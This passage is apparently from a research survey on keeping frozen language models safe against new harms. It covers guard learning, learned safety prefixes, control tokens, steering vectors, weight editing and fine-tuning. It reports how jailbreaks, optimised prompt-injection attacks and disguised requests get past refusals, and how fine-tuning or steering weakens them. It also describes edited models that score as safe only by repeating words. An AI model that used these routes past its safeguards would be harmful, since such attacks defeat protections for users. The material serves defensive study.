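*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work similarly for agents that use tools, although it has no attacker and learns from tasks as they arrive. The main model stays frozen. After every task, the system revises its written safety knowledge, which consists of general instructions, lessons from past cases, procedures, permissions and rules for using the guard's verdicts. At longer intervals, it also trains the guard's weights on the accumulated decisions, penalising missed dangers more heavily than needless blocks.

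Cheng and colleagues ran 1,024 tasks in a fixed order and trained the guard once, after the first 512. With the initial knowledge and guard left unchanged, 28.4% of tasks ended in an unsafe outcome. Updating the written knowledge reduced this to 18.0%, and training the guard as well reduced it to 14.0%. The agent completed 76.1% of tasks, up from 43.8%. SHE, a rival system that also revises written safety components, had unsafe outcomes in 24.1% of tasks and completed 63.9%.

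Most of the improvement therefore came from text that the system could change immediately. The guard's training had less time to take effect, but it cut unsafe outcomes in the second half by a further 7.8 percentage points.

The next test used 300 new tasks, with no further learning. In 200 of them, an attacker tried to misdirect the agent. The other 100 tested whether the agent could avoid causing harm more generally. In Cheng and colleagues' example of this second kind of risk, a user reports power cuts. The agent sends a maintenance crew to part of the grid and then switches the power back on there, which could endanger the crew.

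| Version | Unsafe under attack | Completed under attack | Unsafe on other tasks | Completed on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 20% | 2% | 17% | 73% |
| Guard trained on the first 512 tasks | 0% | 88% | 23% | 68% |
| Guard trained on all 1,024 tasks | 0% | 85% | 17% | 72% |

SafeCoEvo's lessons about attacks carried over to four new work settings, and the agent could complete its tasks instead of being stopped. Learning did not help on the other tasks. The apparent rise to 23% amounts to only six tasks and may be chance. These tasks were randomly split from the same benchmark used for learning, so they were an easier test than a new category of harm would be.

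The learning also relied on the benchmarks' official feedback after every task. A deployed service would have to get this feedback from users, staff or another model, and it would contain the kinds of errors that LiSA was built to handle.

### New attacks on a fixed list of harms

In both Lifelong Safety Alignment and EvoSafety, the attacker can find ways of asking that its developers had not considered, but the harmful requests themselves come from existing datasets. Rewording them doesn't add a new category of harm. Lifelong Safety Alignment took its training and test goals from the same dataset. EvoSafety trained with 6,456 harmful requests from five datasets and tested on a sixth, after removing close matches from the training set.

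EvoSafety's reward makes the attacker even less likely to discover a different kind of harm. The attacker earns nothing if its prompt moves too far from the original request. This rule prevents it from exploiting the judge with meaningless prompts, but it would also earn nothing for a prompt that led to a different kind of harm.

Tests built from existing datasets inherit the datasets' limits. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports that practitioners who reused AdvBench, one of EvoSafety's sources, also adopted its assumptions about what counts as harm. The paper warns that categories fixed in advance may cause testers to overlook unexpected harms.

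Looking for unknown harms requires more open-ended testing, in which people with relevant expertise explore a model without a fixed list of harms to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) treats this as a separate task from testing within known categories. It gave one framework 7% for identifying unknown risks, largely because the testing described in that framework stayed within categories such as harmful or biased output.

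A provider could let the attacker invent its own goals, but the judge would probably still miss a harm that nobody had described to it, such as ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025. After OpenAI's staff identified flattery as a harm, they could have added it to the goals and used the same search to find many more situations in which the model flattered people.

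## Safety patches: learned prefixes and one control token per category

EvoSafety has to run a second model, its helper, to write new advice for each request. Safety policy patching, which Arif and colleagues proposed in November 2025, doesn't need a second model at run time. It uses the same learned prefix for every request to make a frozen model behave more like a safer reference model. MOSAIC, published in March 2026, learns a separate set of numbers for each harm category, so a service can switch categories on and off.

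### Numbers in place of words

A language model starts by looking up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, in a table. The rest of the model accepts any list of the right length, even one that isn't in the table. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, therefore placed invented embeddings in front of the input. Training calculates how a small change in each invented number would affect the probability of the desired answer, then adjusts the numbers to raise that probability while the model's own weights stay frozen.

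The patch consists of 50 invented tokens. In the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, each token's embedding has 4,096 numbers, so the patch adds 50 × 4,096 = 204,800 parameters, or about 0.003% of the model's total.

The numbers in a learned prefix needn't match real words, so the prefix can do more than a written prompt of the same length. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to predict flips of coins with different biases, then looked for prefixes that would prepare a network for one particular coin. Six learned embeddings worked better than the best sequence of six ordinary tokens. But no prefix could fully prepare a network for a coin that might have either of two biases, whereas changing the weights could.

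Genewein and colleagues argue that a prefix mostly selects behaviour the model has already learned and can't teach it something substantially new. Chat models have already learned to refuse, so refusal is well suited to a patch.

### Imitating a safer model

Arif and colleagues train the patch in two stages. First, the reference model answers a set of prompts, and training adjusts the prefix until the frozen model gives similar answers. The second stage uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, a safe one from the reference model (w) and a worse one from the unpatched model (l). If p is an answer's probability without the prefix and p⁺ its probability with it, training minimises

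−log σ(βr), where r = log(p⁺(w) / p(w)) − log(p⁺(l) / p(l)).

As before, σ converts a score into a number between 0 and 1. The constant β was 0.1 in most experiments. If the prefix doubles the probability of the safe answer and halves the probability of the worse one, r is about 1.39, and the penalty falls from 0.693 to 0.626.

Training with only the first stage gave fluent text that was nearly as toxic as before, while training with only the second reduced toxicity but badly damaged the writing. Starting training from the embeddings of a short written instruction instead of random numbers raised the share of prompts that produced no toxic text from 34% to 82%.

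The provider needs only the reference model's answers, not its weights, and the reference model can come from a different family. The provider does need the weights of the model it is patching, because training has to trace the effect of each number in the patch through that whole model.

Training a patch took 1,079 examples and about 1.7 hours of GPU time, compared with roughly 96 hours to train the safer version of LLaMA-2. But the provider can't train the patch until a safer model exists, so the patch's GPU time adds to the time needed to train that model.

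### Toxicity, bias and harmful requests

In the toxicity test, the models continued sentence openings chosen to provoke toxic text, and an opening counted as a failure if any of its 25 continuations was toxic. The bias test measured the share of sentences about people that contained gendered words such as "he" or "her". In the third test, models that further training had made too compliant were given 320 harmful requests.

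| Failure measured | Model | No patch | Written instruction | Patch | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic text | LLaMA-2-7B | 99.2% | 83.1% | 12.5% | 46.7% |
| Toxic text | Llama-3-8B | 98.3% | 89.1% | 45.8% | 35.8% |
| Toxic text | Aya-23-8B | 96.7% | 90.3% | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Gendered words | Vicuna-13B | 33% | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful answers | Mistral-7B | 70.0% | 57.4% | 0% | 0% |

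With the patch, two models produced less toxic text than the model the patch imitated. This is probably because the preferred answer in each training pair was the least toxic of 25 answers from the reference model.

The size of the improvement on LLaMA-2 is uncertain. Other tables in the same paper give its failure rate after patching as 18% with five continuations per prompt and 43% with 25. The paper doesn't explain the differences, though all three figures are far below the unpatched model's.

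The bias result is weaker than it looks. A second measure compares the probabilities that the model gives to female and male pronouns, with 0 meaning perfect balance. On Vicuna-13B, the patch lowered this score only from 0.45 to 0.43, while the safer model scored 0.14. The published examples also suggest that a patch can avoid gendered words by ignoring the prompt. When the smaller Vicuna model was asked to describe a friend who liked grey and another who liked collecting, the patched version wrote almost the same text about both, calling each friend sociable and eager to learn.

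The patch cut the attack success rate on harmful requests to zero for all three models tested. But Arif and colleagues didn't report how often the patched models refused harmless requests. *Sysformer* (2025), which adapts a learned system prompt to each request, reports refusals of both harmful and safe prompts, so this check is feasible for a frozen model.

The patch also stopped every attempt in a test with three attack methods. In one, a language model revised its own prompts but had only five tries per request, and another attack was simplified. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes harder tests of a similar defence, in which five new tokens were trained to make models ignore instructions hidden in documents. With these tokens, hand-written attacks succeeded 0.24% of the time on average. Attacks optimised against the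 defended model succeeded 48.8% of the time, compared with 95.2% without the defence.

A short prefix may also lose influence in a long conversation. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025), which analyses a related method, predicts that a prefix will have less effect on the model's computation when the input is much longer than the prefix. Arif and colleagues used short prompts in their tests.

### Combining patches

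A provider whose model has several known harms would want to apply several patches at once. Arif and colleagues tried three ways of doing this on LLaMA-2: averaging the numbers in separately trained patches, training a second patch to follow a frozen first one, and continuing to train the first patch on the second harm. The last two methods used replay.

| Patch | Prompts with toxic text | Gendered words |
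|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 66% |
| Toxicity only | 43% | 70% |
| Bias only | 0% | 1% |
| Average of the two | 100% | 60% |
| Second patch after the first | 83% | 15% |
| Same patch, trained on toxicity and then bias | 58% | 3% |

Averaging removed the protection against toxicity, and even the best method lost part of it. Replay helped with bias but not toxicity, since the failure rate for toxic text was 58% with or without replay.

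Adding harmful requests as a third problem made the forgetting worse. After continued training, the model responded safely to 94% of harmful requests, but the share of prompts that led to toxic text rose to 85%. With three separate patches in a row, it responded safely to 100% of harmful requests but produced toxic text for 93% of prompts, although the paper describes its patches as "composable".

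### Control tokens for separate categories

*MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained its tokens to work in combination from the start. Its categories are addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex. Ordinary chat models answer the test requests on these subjects, but a service for children might want them refused. Such a service could put the alcohol and betting tokens in front of every request, while a service for adults could leave them out.

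The main tests used two or five tokens per category. Five tokens add 20,480 parameters per category to Llama-3.1-8B. With only one token per category, the model still refused more than 98% of requests in the active categories, but it made more unwanted refusals.

Training teaches the model to give a fixed refusal when a request falls in an active category. For other requests, it compares the model's predictions with and without the tokens and penalises the difference:

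KL = Σ p(x) log(p(x) / p⁺(x)).

The sum runs over the possible next tokens x. Suppose someone asks for a bread recipe, and the frozen model has a 90% chance of beginning with an answer and a 10% chance of beginning with a refusal. If the control tokens changed this to 50% each, the penalty would be 0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.5), or about 0.37. The penalty would be zero if they changed nothing. The frozen model therefore serves as the reference for harmless requests, so no safer model is needed.

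Five categories can form 31 combinations, and each new category roughly doubles that number. To limit the training required, Peng and colleagues set a fixed total of training data for all pairs, another for all groups of three, and so on, then divide each total among the combinations of that size. Joint training was essential. When they trained each category's tokens separately, the model refused only about half of the forbidden requests with two categories active and about a third with three. This is roughly what one would expect if only one category's tokens worked.

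With joint training and five tokens per category, Llama-3.1-8B refused 99.8% of forbidden requests with one category active and 100% with four. With written instructions, the refusal rate fell from 76.7% to 44.5% as categories were added. OpenAI found a similar but smaller drop when it gave gpt-oss-safeguard several policies at once.

The expansion test began with two categories and added others while keeping the earlier tokens fixed. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

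| Categories | Forbidden requests refused | Other requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Two at the start | 99.8% | 4.3% |
| One added | 99.4% | 2.1% |
| Two added together | 99.6% | 2.3% |
| Two added one after the other | 99.8% | 2.8% |

The new tokens evidently didn't disrupt the old ones, unlike Arif and colleagues' patches. A smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, gave similar results, although its unwanted refusals rose from 3.3% to 4.2% when categories were added one after another.

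Unwanted refusals on the larger model may have fallen partly because of how the test works. As more categories become active, fewer related ones remain that the model can wrongly refuse. The test also covered only four categories, all drawn from one collection of generated requests, with about 100 test cases each. A provider with dozens of categories can't assume that the tokens will still work together.

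MOSAIC also succeeds partly because its task is simple. Its tokens have to distinguish between subjects, but they never have to produce a careful answer. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) compared training on a fixed refusal with training on a fixed, unrelated sentence and found that models learned the two in much the same way. The paper suggests that fixed refusals are easy to learn but also easily overwritten by later fine-tuning.

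### How far the software comparison holds

Arif and colleagues compare their patch to a software update, which is a good comparison for distribution. The patch is 4.71 megabytes and the full model is about 13 gigabytes, so a customer could download the patch in under a second. If it caused trouble, the customer could remove it and have exactly the same model as before.

A learned prefix corrects a model quite differently from the way a software patch corrects a program. If an online shop accepts orders for a negative number of items, a programmer can find the line responsible and add a rule that rejects such orders. Anyone with access to the code can read the rule, and the part of the program that prints receipts stays the same. A learned prefix instead makes some answers more likely and others less likely. Even in LLaMA-2's best result, one prompt in eight still led to toxic text at least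 once in 25 attempts.

The prefix also affects harmless requests. The toxicity patch barely changed the two Llama models' general knowledge scores, but it lowered Aya-23's from 49.4% to 44.0% and its score on computer security questions from 66% to 52%. Software updates can break other features too, but programmers can often trace the fault to a particular change. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* that learned prompts have no readily interpretable meaning, so a provider can't inspect one to see what else it will change.

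CSET's *Hacking AI* warns that developers often can't patch weaknesses in machine learning systems as they would ordinary software. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a reason this applies to prompt injection. A database program can keep commands separate from data, but current language models enforce no such boundary. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that learned tokens made hidden instructions less effective without removing the underlying weakness.

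### What a new category still needs

Before either method can cover a new harm, someone has to identify the harm, collect examples and train new numbers for each model in use. MOSAIC used about 300 training requests per category, along with harmless ones. Policy patching also needs a model that already handles the harm well, and OpenAI had no such model for delusion and emotional reliance in the spring of 2025.

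After OpenAI improved GPT-5 that October, a patch might in principle have given GPT-4o some of the new behaviour. But Arif and colleagues didn't test a patch on a task like that, which requires careful conversation.

Neither paper holds out a harm category and tests whether patches for other categories protect against it. Arif and colleagues come closest by testing the toxicity patch on bias and the bias patch on toxicity. The toxicity patch didn't reduce bias, and the share of gendered words rose slightly. The bias patch eliminated toxic text, but the output was so repetitive that Arif and colleagues don't count this as protection against a second harm.

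MOSAIC's training discourages the tokens for one category from protecting against harms in another. If the betting tokens made the model refuse a request about alcohol while the alcohol tokens were off, Peng and colleagues would count that as an error. The low rate of unwanted refusals helps a service that wants precise control, but it also suggests that existing tokens would do little against a harm that has no tokens yet.

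## Steering and editing: does correcting one kind of harm correct others?

Safety patches work through the model's input. Steering and weight editing act further inside the model, on its activations and its weights.

Either method could protect against more harms than the one the provider meant to correct. If a model recognises fraud, hate speech and violence through one internal signal, a correction for fraud should also help with the other two. Experiments suggest that correcting one harm helps somewhat with others that the model already refuses. There is no similar evidence for harms that the model hasn't learned to recognise.

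### Building a steering vector

In *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models*, Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) made a separate steering vector for each category of harm. The operator needs access to the model's activations but doesn't have to train anything.

First, the operator collects unsafe texts from one category, such as hate speech, and safe texts to compare them with. The model reads all of them, and the operator records its activations at one of its layers, the successive stages of its computation. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

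ω = average(safe) − average(unsafe).

When the model later answers a request, the operator adds the vector to the activations a at the same layer, for every token:

a′ = a + mω.

The multiplier m sets the strength of the correction. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose two safe texts produce the activations (2, 6) and (4, 4), and two unsafe texts produce (5, 1) and (7, 3). The safe average is (3, 5) and the unsafe average is (6, 2). Subtracting the unsafe average from the safe one gives the steering vector, (−3, 3).

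A new request gives activations of (6, 3), which is close to the unsafe average. With m = 0.5, steering moves them to (4.5, 4.5), which is closer to the safe average. With m = 2, it moves them to (0, 9), which is farther from the safe average than where they started. The model has rarely continued from activations like (0, 9), so it may write nonsense.

The operator adds the same vector whether or not the request is harmful. With m = 0.5, a harmless request at (3, 5) would move to (1.5, 6.5), even though it needed no correction.

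### Steering one category at a time

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested three categories from CatQA, a collection of harmful questions in 11 categories. They made two kinds of vector, which differed in their safe texts. One kind used harmless questions that GPT-4 wrote on the same topic as each harmful question, and the other used ordinary instructions on any topic. The table gives the share of unsafe answers, as judged by GPT-4, at the layer that worked best.

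| Category | Llama 2, no steering | Llama 2, same-topic safe texts | Llama 2, ordinary safe texts | Llama 3, no steering | Llama 3, either vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 70% | 60% | 60% | 87.5% | 0% |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 80% | 65% | 0% | 92.5% | 0% |
| Physical harm | 80% | 55% | 0% | 80% | 0% |

The zeros are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. With same-topic safe texts, Llama 3's coherence fell by about one point in every category, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 4, so some answers may have been safe only because they made little sense. The test was also small. One category had 50 questions, and its rate of 92.5% implies that only 40 of them were used for testing.

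Ordinary instructions worked at least as well as same-topic questions, so the method doesn't require collecting safe questions on the same topic as the unsafe ones. But using ordinary instructions makes it harder to tell what the vector represents. Subtraction largely cancels out a topic that both sets of texts share. If only the unsafe texts are about violence, the vector may partly push the model away from that subject, which wouldn't help prevent harmful responses about fraud.

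On a second dataset, with 150 to 200 test prompts per category, steering cut the share of prompts that Llama 3 answered unsafely from 61–85% to 1–3%. Llama 2 still gave unsafe answers to 32–58% of the prompts.

Three of the same researchers later developed the method into SafeSteer (Ghosh, Ziser and colleagues, 2025, *SAFESTEER*). They wanted the model to stay on topic instead of refusing, because a character in a crime game, for example, has to be able to talk about crime. When asked for the easiest way to win a fight, the unsteered model suggested killing the opponent, while the steered one recommended fighting fairly and controlling one's emotions.

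Ghosh and colleagues compared SafeSteer with two earlier steering methods on a chat version of Llama 2. With SafeSteer, the model's answers scored 3.0 to 3.5 for helpfulness, close to the unsteered model's 3.1 to 3.3, while the earlier methods scored about 1.9 and 2.7. This chat model was already fairly safe, so the comparison mainly measures how much steering damages the answers. For unsafe answers on CatQA, the paper repeats the 2024 figures, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

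Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that SafeSteer doesn't perform well enough to be a service's only safety filter, because unsafe answers remain too common for some models and categories. In their experiments, they also knew each prompt's category and could use the matching vector. A live service would need a classifier to choose the vector, and the classifier could miss a new category just as a guard can.

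### One signal of harm or several?

Neither steering study tested a vector made for one category on another. Studies of how models represent harm give some idea of what would happen.

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, separated what categories of harm share from what is specific to each. For each of the 11 CatQA categories, they wrote 100 pairs of prompts that were similar in form but differed in intent. For example, they paired a question about using a stolen ID to claim someone's tax refund with one about filing for one's own. They averaged the difference in activations between paired prompts to get a harm vector for each category. They used another 100 pairs, drawn from all the categories, to get a general harm vector.

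They then removed the general part from each category's vector. If c is the category vector and g is the general one, scaled to length 1, the remainder is

r = c − (c · g)g.

For example, if g is (1, 0) and c is (4, 3), the shared part is (4, 0) and the remainder is (0, 3). If the general vector captured everything a model represents about harm, the remainder would contain only the topic.

To test this, Park and colleagues added each remainder to the activations for harmless instructions and asked three models whether the instruction could cause harm. The remainders for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence made the models judge harmless instructions as harmful much more often. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects. The other five, which include fraud, economic harm and malware, had little or no effect. The order of the categories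 by size of effect was nearly the same in all three models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97, where 1 means an identical order.

The models seem to have both a general signal for harm and some signals for specific kinds of harm. A correction based only on the general signal would probably miss part of how a model represents hate speech. It might work better for fraud, where removing the general signal left little sign of harm.

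Recognising harm didn't always lead to refusal. In Qwen2.5-7B, the remainder for hate speech raised the share of instructions judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1% of them. The remainder for illegal activity raised harmful judgments by 5.1 points but made the model refuse 7.1%.

Most of the category-specific remainders also strengthened the general signal in later layers, more than random directions did, even though they shared no component with the general vector at the layer where the researchers added them. Correcting one category of harm could therefore affect others, even if the categories look unrelated at the layer where the operator applies the correction.

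Park and colleagues steered only harmless instructions, so they didn't measure protection against harmful ones.

### From recognising harm to refusing

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses sparse autoencoders to examine how a model gets from recognizing a harmful request to refusing it. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's activations down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often tell what a feature represents, such as drugs or violence, by reading the texts that activate it.

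The researchers looked for the 20 features that most influenced refusal in each of seven CatQA categories, in both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. All seven categories shared seven of these features in Gemma and ten in Llama. Changing the shared features affected refusals much more than changing the category-specific ones, even in the category each specific feature belonged to.

The features specific to each category of harm appear to activate before the refusal features that all seven categories share. A request about drugs, for instance, would first activate drug-related features, which would then activate the shared refusal features. When Yeo and colleagues suppressed the category-specific features, activity in the shared ones fell by about half in both models. Suppressing much larger sets of random features reduced it by only 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama.

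This could explain why one type of attack can work for many kinds of harm. When disguised requests succeeded against Llama, the refusal features were 40% less active than for plainly worded versions of the same requests, but the harm features were only 10% less active. The model still largely represented the requests as harmful but didn't refuse them. Strengthening the shared refusal features might therefore help against such attacks whatever the kind of harm, although it could also make the model refuse more harmless requests.

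A model could fail to refuse a new kind of harm because it has no feature that marks the request as harmful, so nothing activates its refusal features. Neither study tested this case, because both selected harms that the models already refused. Park and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt, and Yeo and colleagues used only categories with a refusal rate above 80%.

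Yeo and colleagues also used the shared refusal features to classify requests. They trained small classifiers on plainly worded requests and tested them on disguised harmful requests that had got past the model. Classifiers that used only the refusal features scored 85% for Gemma and 66% for Llama, while those that used all the activations scored 52% and 3%.

The paper presents this as better performance on unfamiliar attacks, but its explanation suggests that "harmless" counted as the correct label for the disguised requests. If so, the high scores show only that the features reflected the model's failure to refuse. The Llama classifier that scored 3% would then have correctly labelled nearly all the attacks harmful.

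### Borrowing a correction from other behaviours

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, tested more directly whether a correction carries over. They worked on a side effect of steering, in which vectors that change a model's general behaviour can also weaken its refusals, even when the behaviour seems unrelated to safety.

One study tested steering vectors for corrigibility (accepting correction from people), power-seeking and self-awareness. Across these three behaviours and seven attack scenarios, steering raised the average attack success rate from 24.5% to 35.0% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 1.5% to 12.5% on Llama-3.1-8B. On Llama, steering towards or away from the behaviours could weaken refusals, so an operator who steers a model away from power-seeking could make it easier to attack.

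Their method, CAST, learns one direction to remove from each steering vector, using the same subtraction Park and colleagues used. It is trained to find a direction whose removal restores refusals, keeps the intended change in behaviour and doesn't add false refusals. The model's weights stay frozen. After the correction, the average attack success rate was 2.3% on Llama and 15.7% on Qwen2.5-7B, which was lower than Qwen's rate without steering.

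In one experiment on Llama, removing the limit on false refusals from training raised false refusals by 13.2 percentage points. Removing both that limit and the requirement to preserve the intended behaviour raised them by 50.4 points.

The directions learned for the three behaviours were similar but not identical. To test whether they could be reused, Li and Kasneci averaged them and removed the average from a vector for a fourth behaviour, sycophancy. They did this only on Qwen2.5-7B.

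| Correction to the sycophancy vector | Change in attack success rate, compared with no steering |
|---|---|
| None | +10.6 points |
| Average of the three other corrections | +4.7 points |
| Its own correction | −5.5 points |

The borrowed correction removed a little over half of the increase. Its effect was 5.9 points, compared with 16.1 for a correction made for the sycophancy vector. A provider could use a borrowed correction while training a specific one, but couldn't rely on the borrowed one to restore the original level of safety.

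Corrections carried over better to new attacks than to new harms. CAST trained on three simple attack types but also worked against three automated ones it hadn't trained on. In every combination of model, steering strength and attack, the corrected vectors raised the attack success rate by less than five points. Guards showed the same pattern in held-out tests.

All the corrections repair the same kind of damage to refusals, and the four behaviours aren't harm categories. Applying a correction for fraud to hate speech would be a different task. The sycophancy vector was also a weak example, because it raised measured sycophancy by only 0.05 on a ten-point scale before correction.

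### Editing weights from one example

Weight editing builds the correction into the model, so an operator doesn't have to add a steering vector every time the model runs. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early method called DINM and a benchmark for it, SafeEdit. The benchmark combines 540 harmful questions in nine categories with 48 attack prompts.

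DINM needs one attacked request, with an unsafe answer and a safe one. It runs both answers through the model and finds the layer where their activations differ most:

layer = the ℓ that maximises ‖hₗ(safe) − hₗ(unsafe)‖.

Here hₗ is the list of activations after layer ℓ, and the bars denote the distance between the two lists. If the distances at four layers were 2, 5, 9 and 6, DINM would choose the third. It then adjusts one block of weights in that layer over a few training steps and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Training minimises

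L = k × (−log P(safe answer)) + KL.

The first term falls as the safe answer becomes more likely, and k sets its weight. The KL term, similar to the one in MOSAIC, penalises changes in the model's response to an ordinary question.

Wang and colleagues tested each edited model on the original request and on variations of it. The table gives the share of safe answers.

| Test request | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after | Mistral before | Mistral after |
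|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request used for the edit | 44.4% | 96.0% | 41.3% | 95.4% |
| Same question, no attack | 84.3% | 95.6% | 50.0% | 99.2% |
| Different question, same attack | 46.6% | 96.6% | 43.3% | 99.6% |
| Same question, different attack | 22.0% | 77.3% | 47.2% | 95.0% |
| Different question and attack | 21.2% | 77.5% | 48.7% | 93.6% |

The benchmark doesn't give a separate score for questions from other categories. But if the different questions came evenly from all nine categories, about eight in nine would have been outside the edited category. An edit that worked only within its own category could then have raised Llama 2's score in the last row from 21% to about 30% at most. The score rose to 77.5%, which suggests that the correction spread widely across categories.

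For Llama 2, the edit worked less well on a different attack than on a different question. This makes sense because the model already gave safe answers to 84% of the questions when there was no attack, so the edit mainly had to stop the attack from disabling its refusals. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether the edit would work on harms that Llama 2 would have helped with even without an attack.

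Mistral's result is harder to explain because the model gave safe answers to only half of the plain questions before the edit. DINM also adds a short instruction about giving the right response to every request, which may account for some of the improvement.

The edits made both models slightly worse at other tasks. Mistral's score on general knowledge questions fell from 51.2 to 47.5, and its summarisation score fell from 16.4 to 13.0. These tests wouldn't show whether the edits made the models refuse harmless questions about crime or medicine.

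### When a safe answer is only repetition

*On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports another possible reason for high safety scores. Some edited models answered harmful requests by repeating a single word, such as "car", which a safety classifier counts as safe because it contains nothing harmful.

At a fairly strong setting, DINM almost eliminated unsafe answers in six newer and older models. But most of the models also repeated themselves a lot, and three, including a version of Mistral-7B, produced almost nothing but repetition. Only Qwen2-7B gave safe answers without noticeable repetition. Weaker edits caused less repetition but left more unsafe answers.

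These results make Wang and colleagues' safety scores hard to interpret without reading the models' answers, though they don't show that the scores came mostly from repetition. Wang and colleagues' measure of fluency, which is low for repetitive text, fell only from 5.3 to 4.6 for Mistral. To account for repetition, Dong and colleagues counted both unsafe and repetitive answers as failures and chose new settings for each model to keep the total low.

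### Several edits to one model

In the original tests, researchers edited the model once, tested it and restored it before the next edit, but a provider would need to keep every correction. Dong and colleagues applied DINM to ten harmful requests in turn, keeping each edit, and tested the model on all ten after every edit. If the corrections were compatible, the number of failures should have fallen steadily.

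It did so only for Llama 2. Llama 3, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B became much more repetitive as the edits accumulated. Ministral-8B didn't, but it gave more unsafe answers, which suggests that later edits undid earlier ones.

On Qwen2-7B, the first few edits also made the model safer on requests not yet used for editing, but after more than eight edits its results got worse. A correction can therefore help with other requests and still conflict with later corrections. The experiment used ten randomly sampled requests in one random order, so it doesn't show whether edits for different categories conflict more than edits within one category. Even so, a provider that has to respond to several new threats a month would soon need more than ten edits.

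A provider can remove a steering vector as easily as a safety patch. To undo the third in a series of weight edits, however, it has to restore the weights from before that edit and repeat every later one.

### Edits in other languages

Dong and colleagues also translated 100 test cases from English into eight other languages. Two people checked Qwen2-7B's English and Chinese answers. Before editing, they judged 88 of the English answers and 90 of the Chinese ones unsafe. The table gives the number still unsafe after editing with DINM or with FT-M, a more general editing method.

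| Method | Edited and tested in English | Edited and tested in Chinese | Edited in English, tested in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINM | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| FT-M | 29 | 82 | 41 |

With DINM, an English edit protected the model in Chinese as well as a Chinese edit did. With FT-M, a Chinese edit had little effect, but an English edit more than halved the number of unsafe Chinese answers.

English edits carried over to other languages best in Qwen2-7B with DINM. In most of the other models, they gave much less protection in other languages. Editing directly in the target language didn't work reliably either. DINM did much worse in lower-resource languages such as Bengali and Hindi, and for some languages it left Ministral less safe than before. A provider that fixes a fault in English would have to check every other language it supports, and read enough of the answers to be sure they aren't just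 repetition.

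## Customer fine-tuning: keeping safety and restoring it afterwards

A provider's own safety edits can undo one another. Customers who fine-tune a model, usually for reasons unrelated to safety, can also weaken its refusals by accident.

On a fine-tuning service, the customer supplies the examples and the provider does the training. For example, a travel agency might upload 5,000 questions from travellers with the answers it wants. The provider trains the model on these, often through a small adapter, and then runs it on its own computers. The agency sends requests to the model but never receives the weights. The provider can't control what the agency uploads, but it chooses the training method and any safety data to add.

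### Why harmless examples weaken refusals

Ordinary fine-tuning minimises −log P(answer | request), averaged over the customer's examples. This formula has no term for refusals, so training will change the weights to make those answers slightly more likely even if the same change makes the model much less likely to refuse requests for help with fraud.

*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measures how fine-tuning affects the safety of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model from Meta. The researchers trained the model separately on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, on school mathematics, and on database code. The table gives the attack success rate on a different set of harmful requests. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

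| Training data | Before | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 1.5% | 95.5% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 1.5% | 7.6% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| Database code | 1.5% | 28.5% | 36.4% | 45.0% |

Fine-tuning on harmful data did nearly all of its damage in the first five epochs. Mathematics data did much less damage, but it still raised the rate at which the model answered harmful requests almost tenfold. The code data was harmless, yet after training on it the model answered nearly half of the harmful requests. The code dataset was at least seven times as large as the mathematics one, so the amount of training may explain part of the difference.

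Zhang and colleagues explain the loss of safety by comparing gradients, which show how to change each weight to improve the model's performance on a set of examples. The gradients for safety examples lay close to a few directions, while those for mathematics and code spread over many more. The two kinds of gradient often pointed partly against each other, so each training step that improved the model's code could slightly reduce its safety, and these reductions add up over a long training run.

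Longer training also weakened the defences in the same experiment. When Zhang and colleagues mixed safety examples into the harmful dataset, attacks succeeded 25.4% of the time after five epochs and 64.7% after twenty. With the best of four defences, the rate rose from 4.6% to 26.4% over the same period.

*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) cites earlier research suggesting that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, which later training can easily change. The paper's own results suggest that a fine-tuned model can lose much of its tendency to refuse any request, harmful or harmless. Training Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks raised its average attack success rate from 5.8% to 33.5% and lowered its false refusal rate on a hard set of harmless requests from 72.4% to 12.3%. A customer might notice only the drop in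 false refusals and think the model had improved.

### Six ways to limit forgetting

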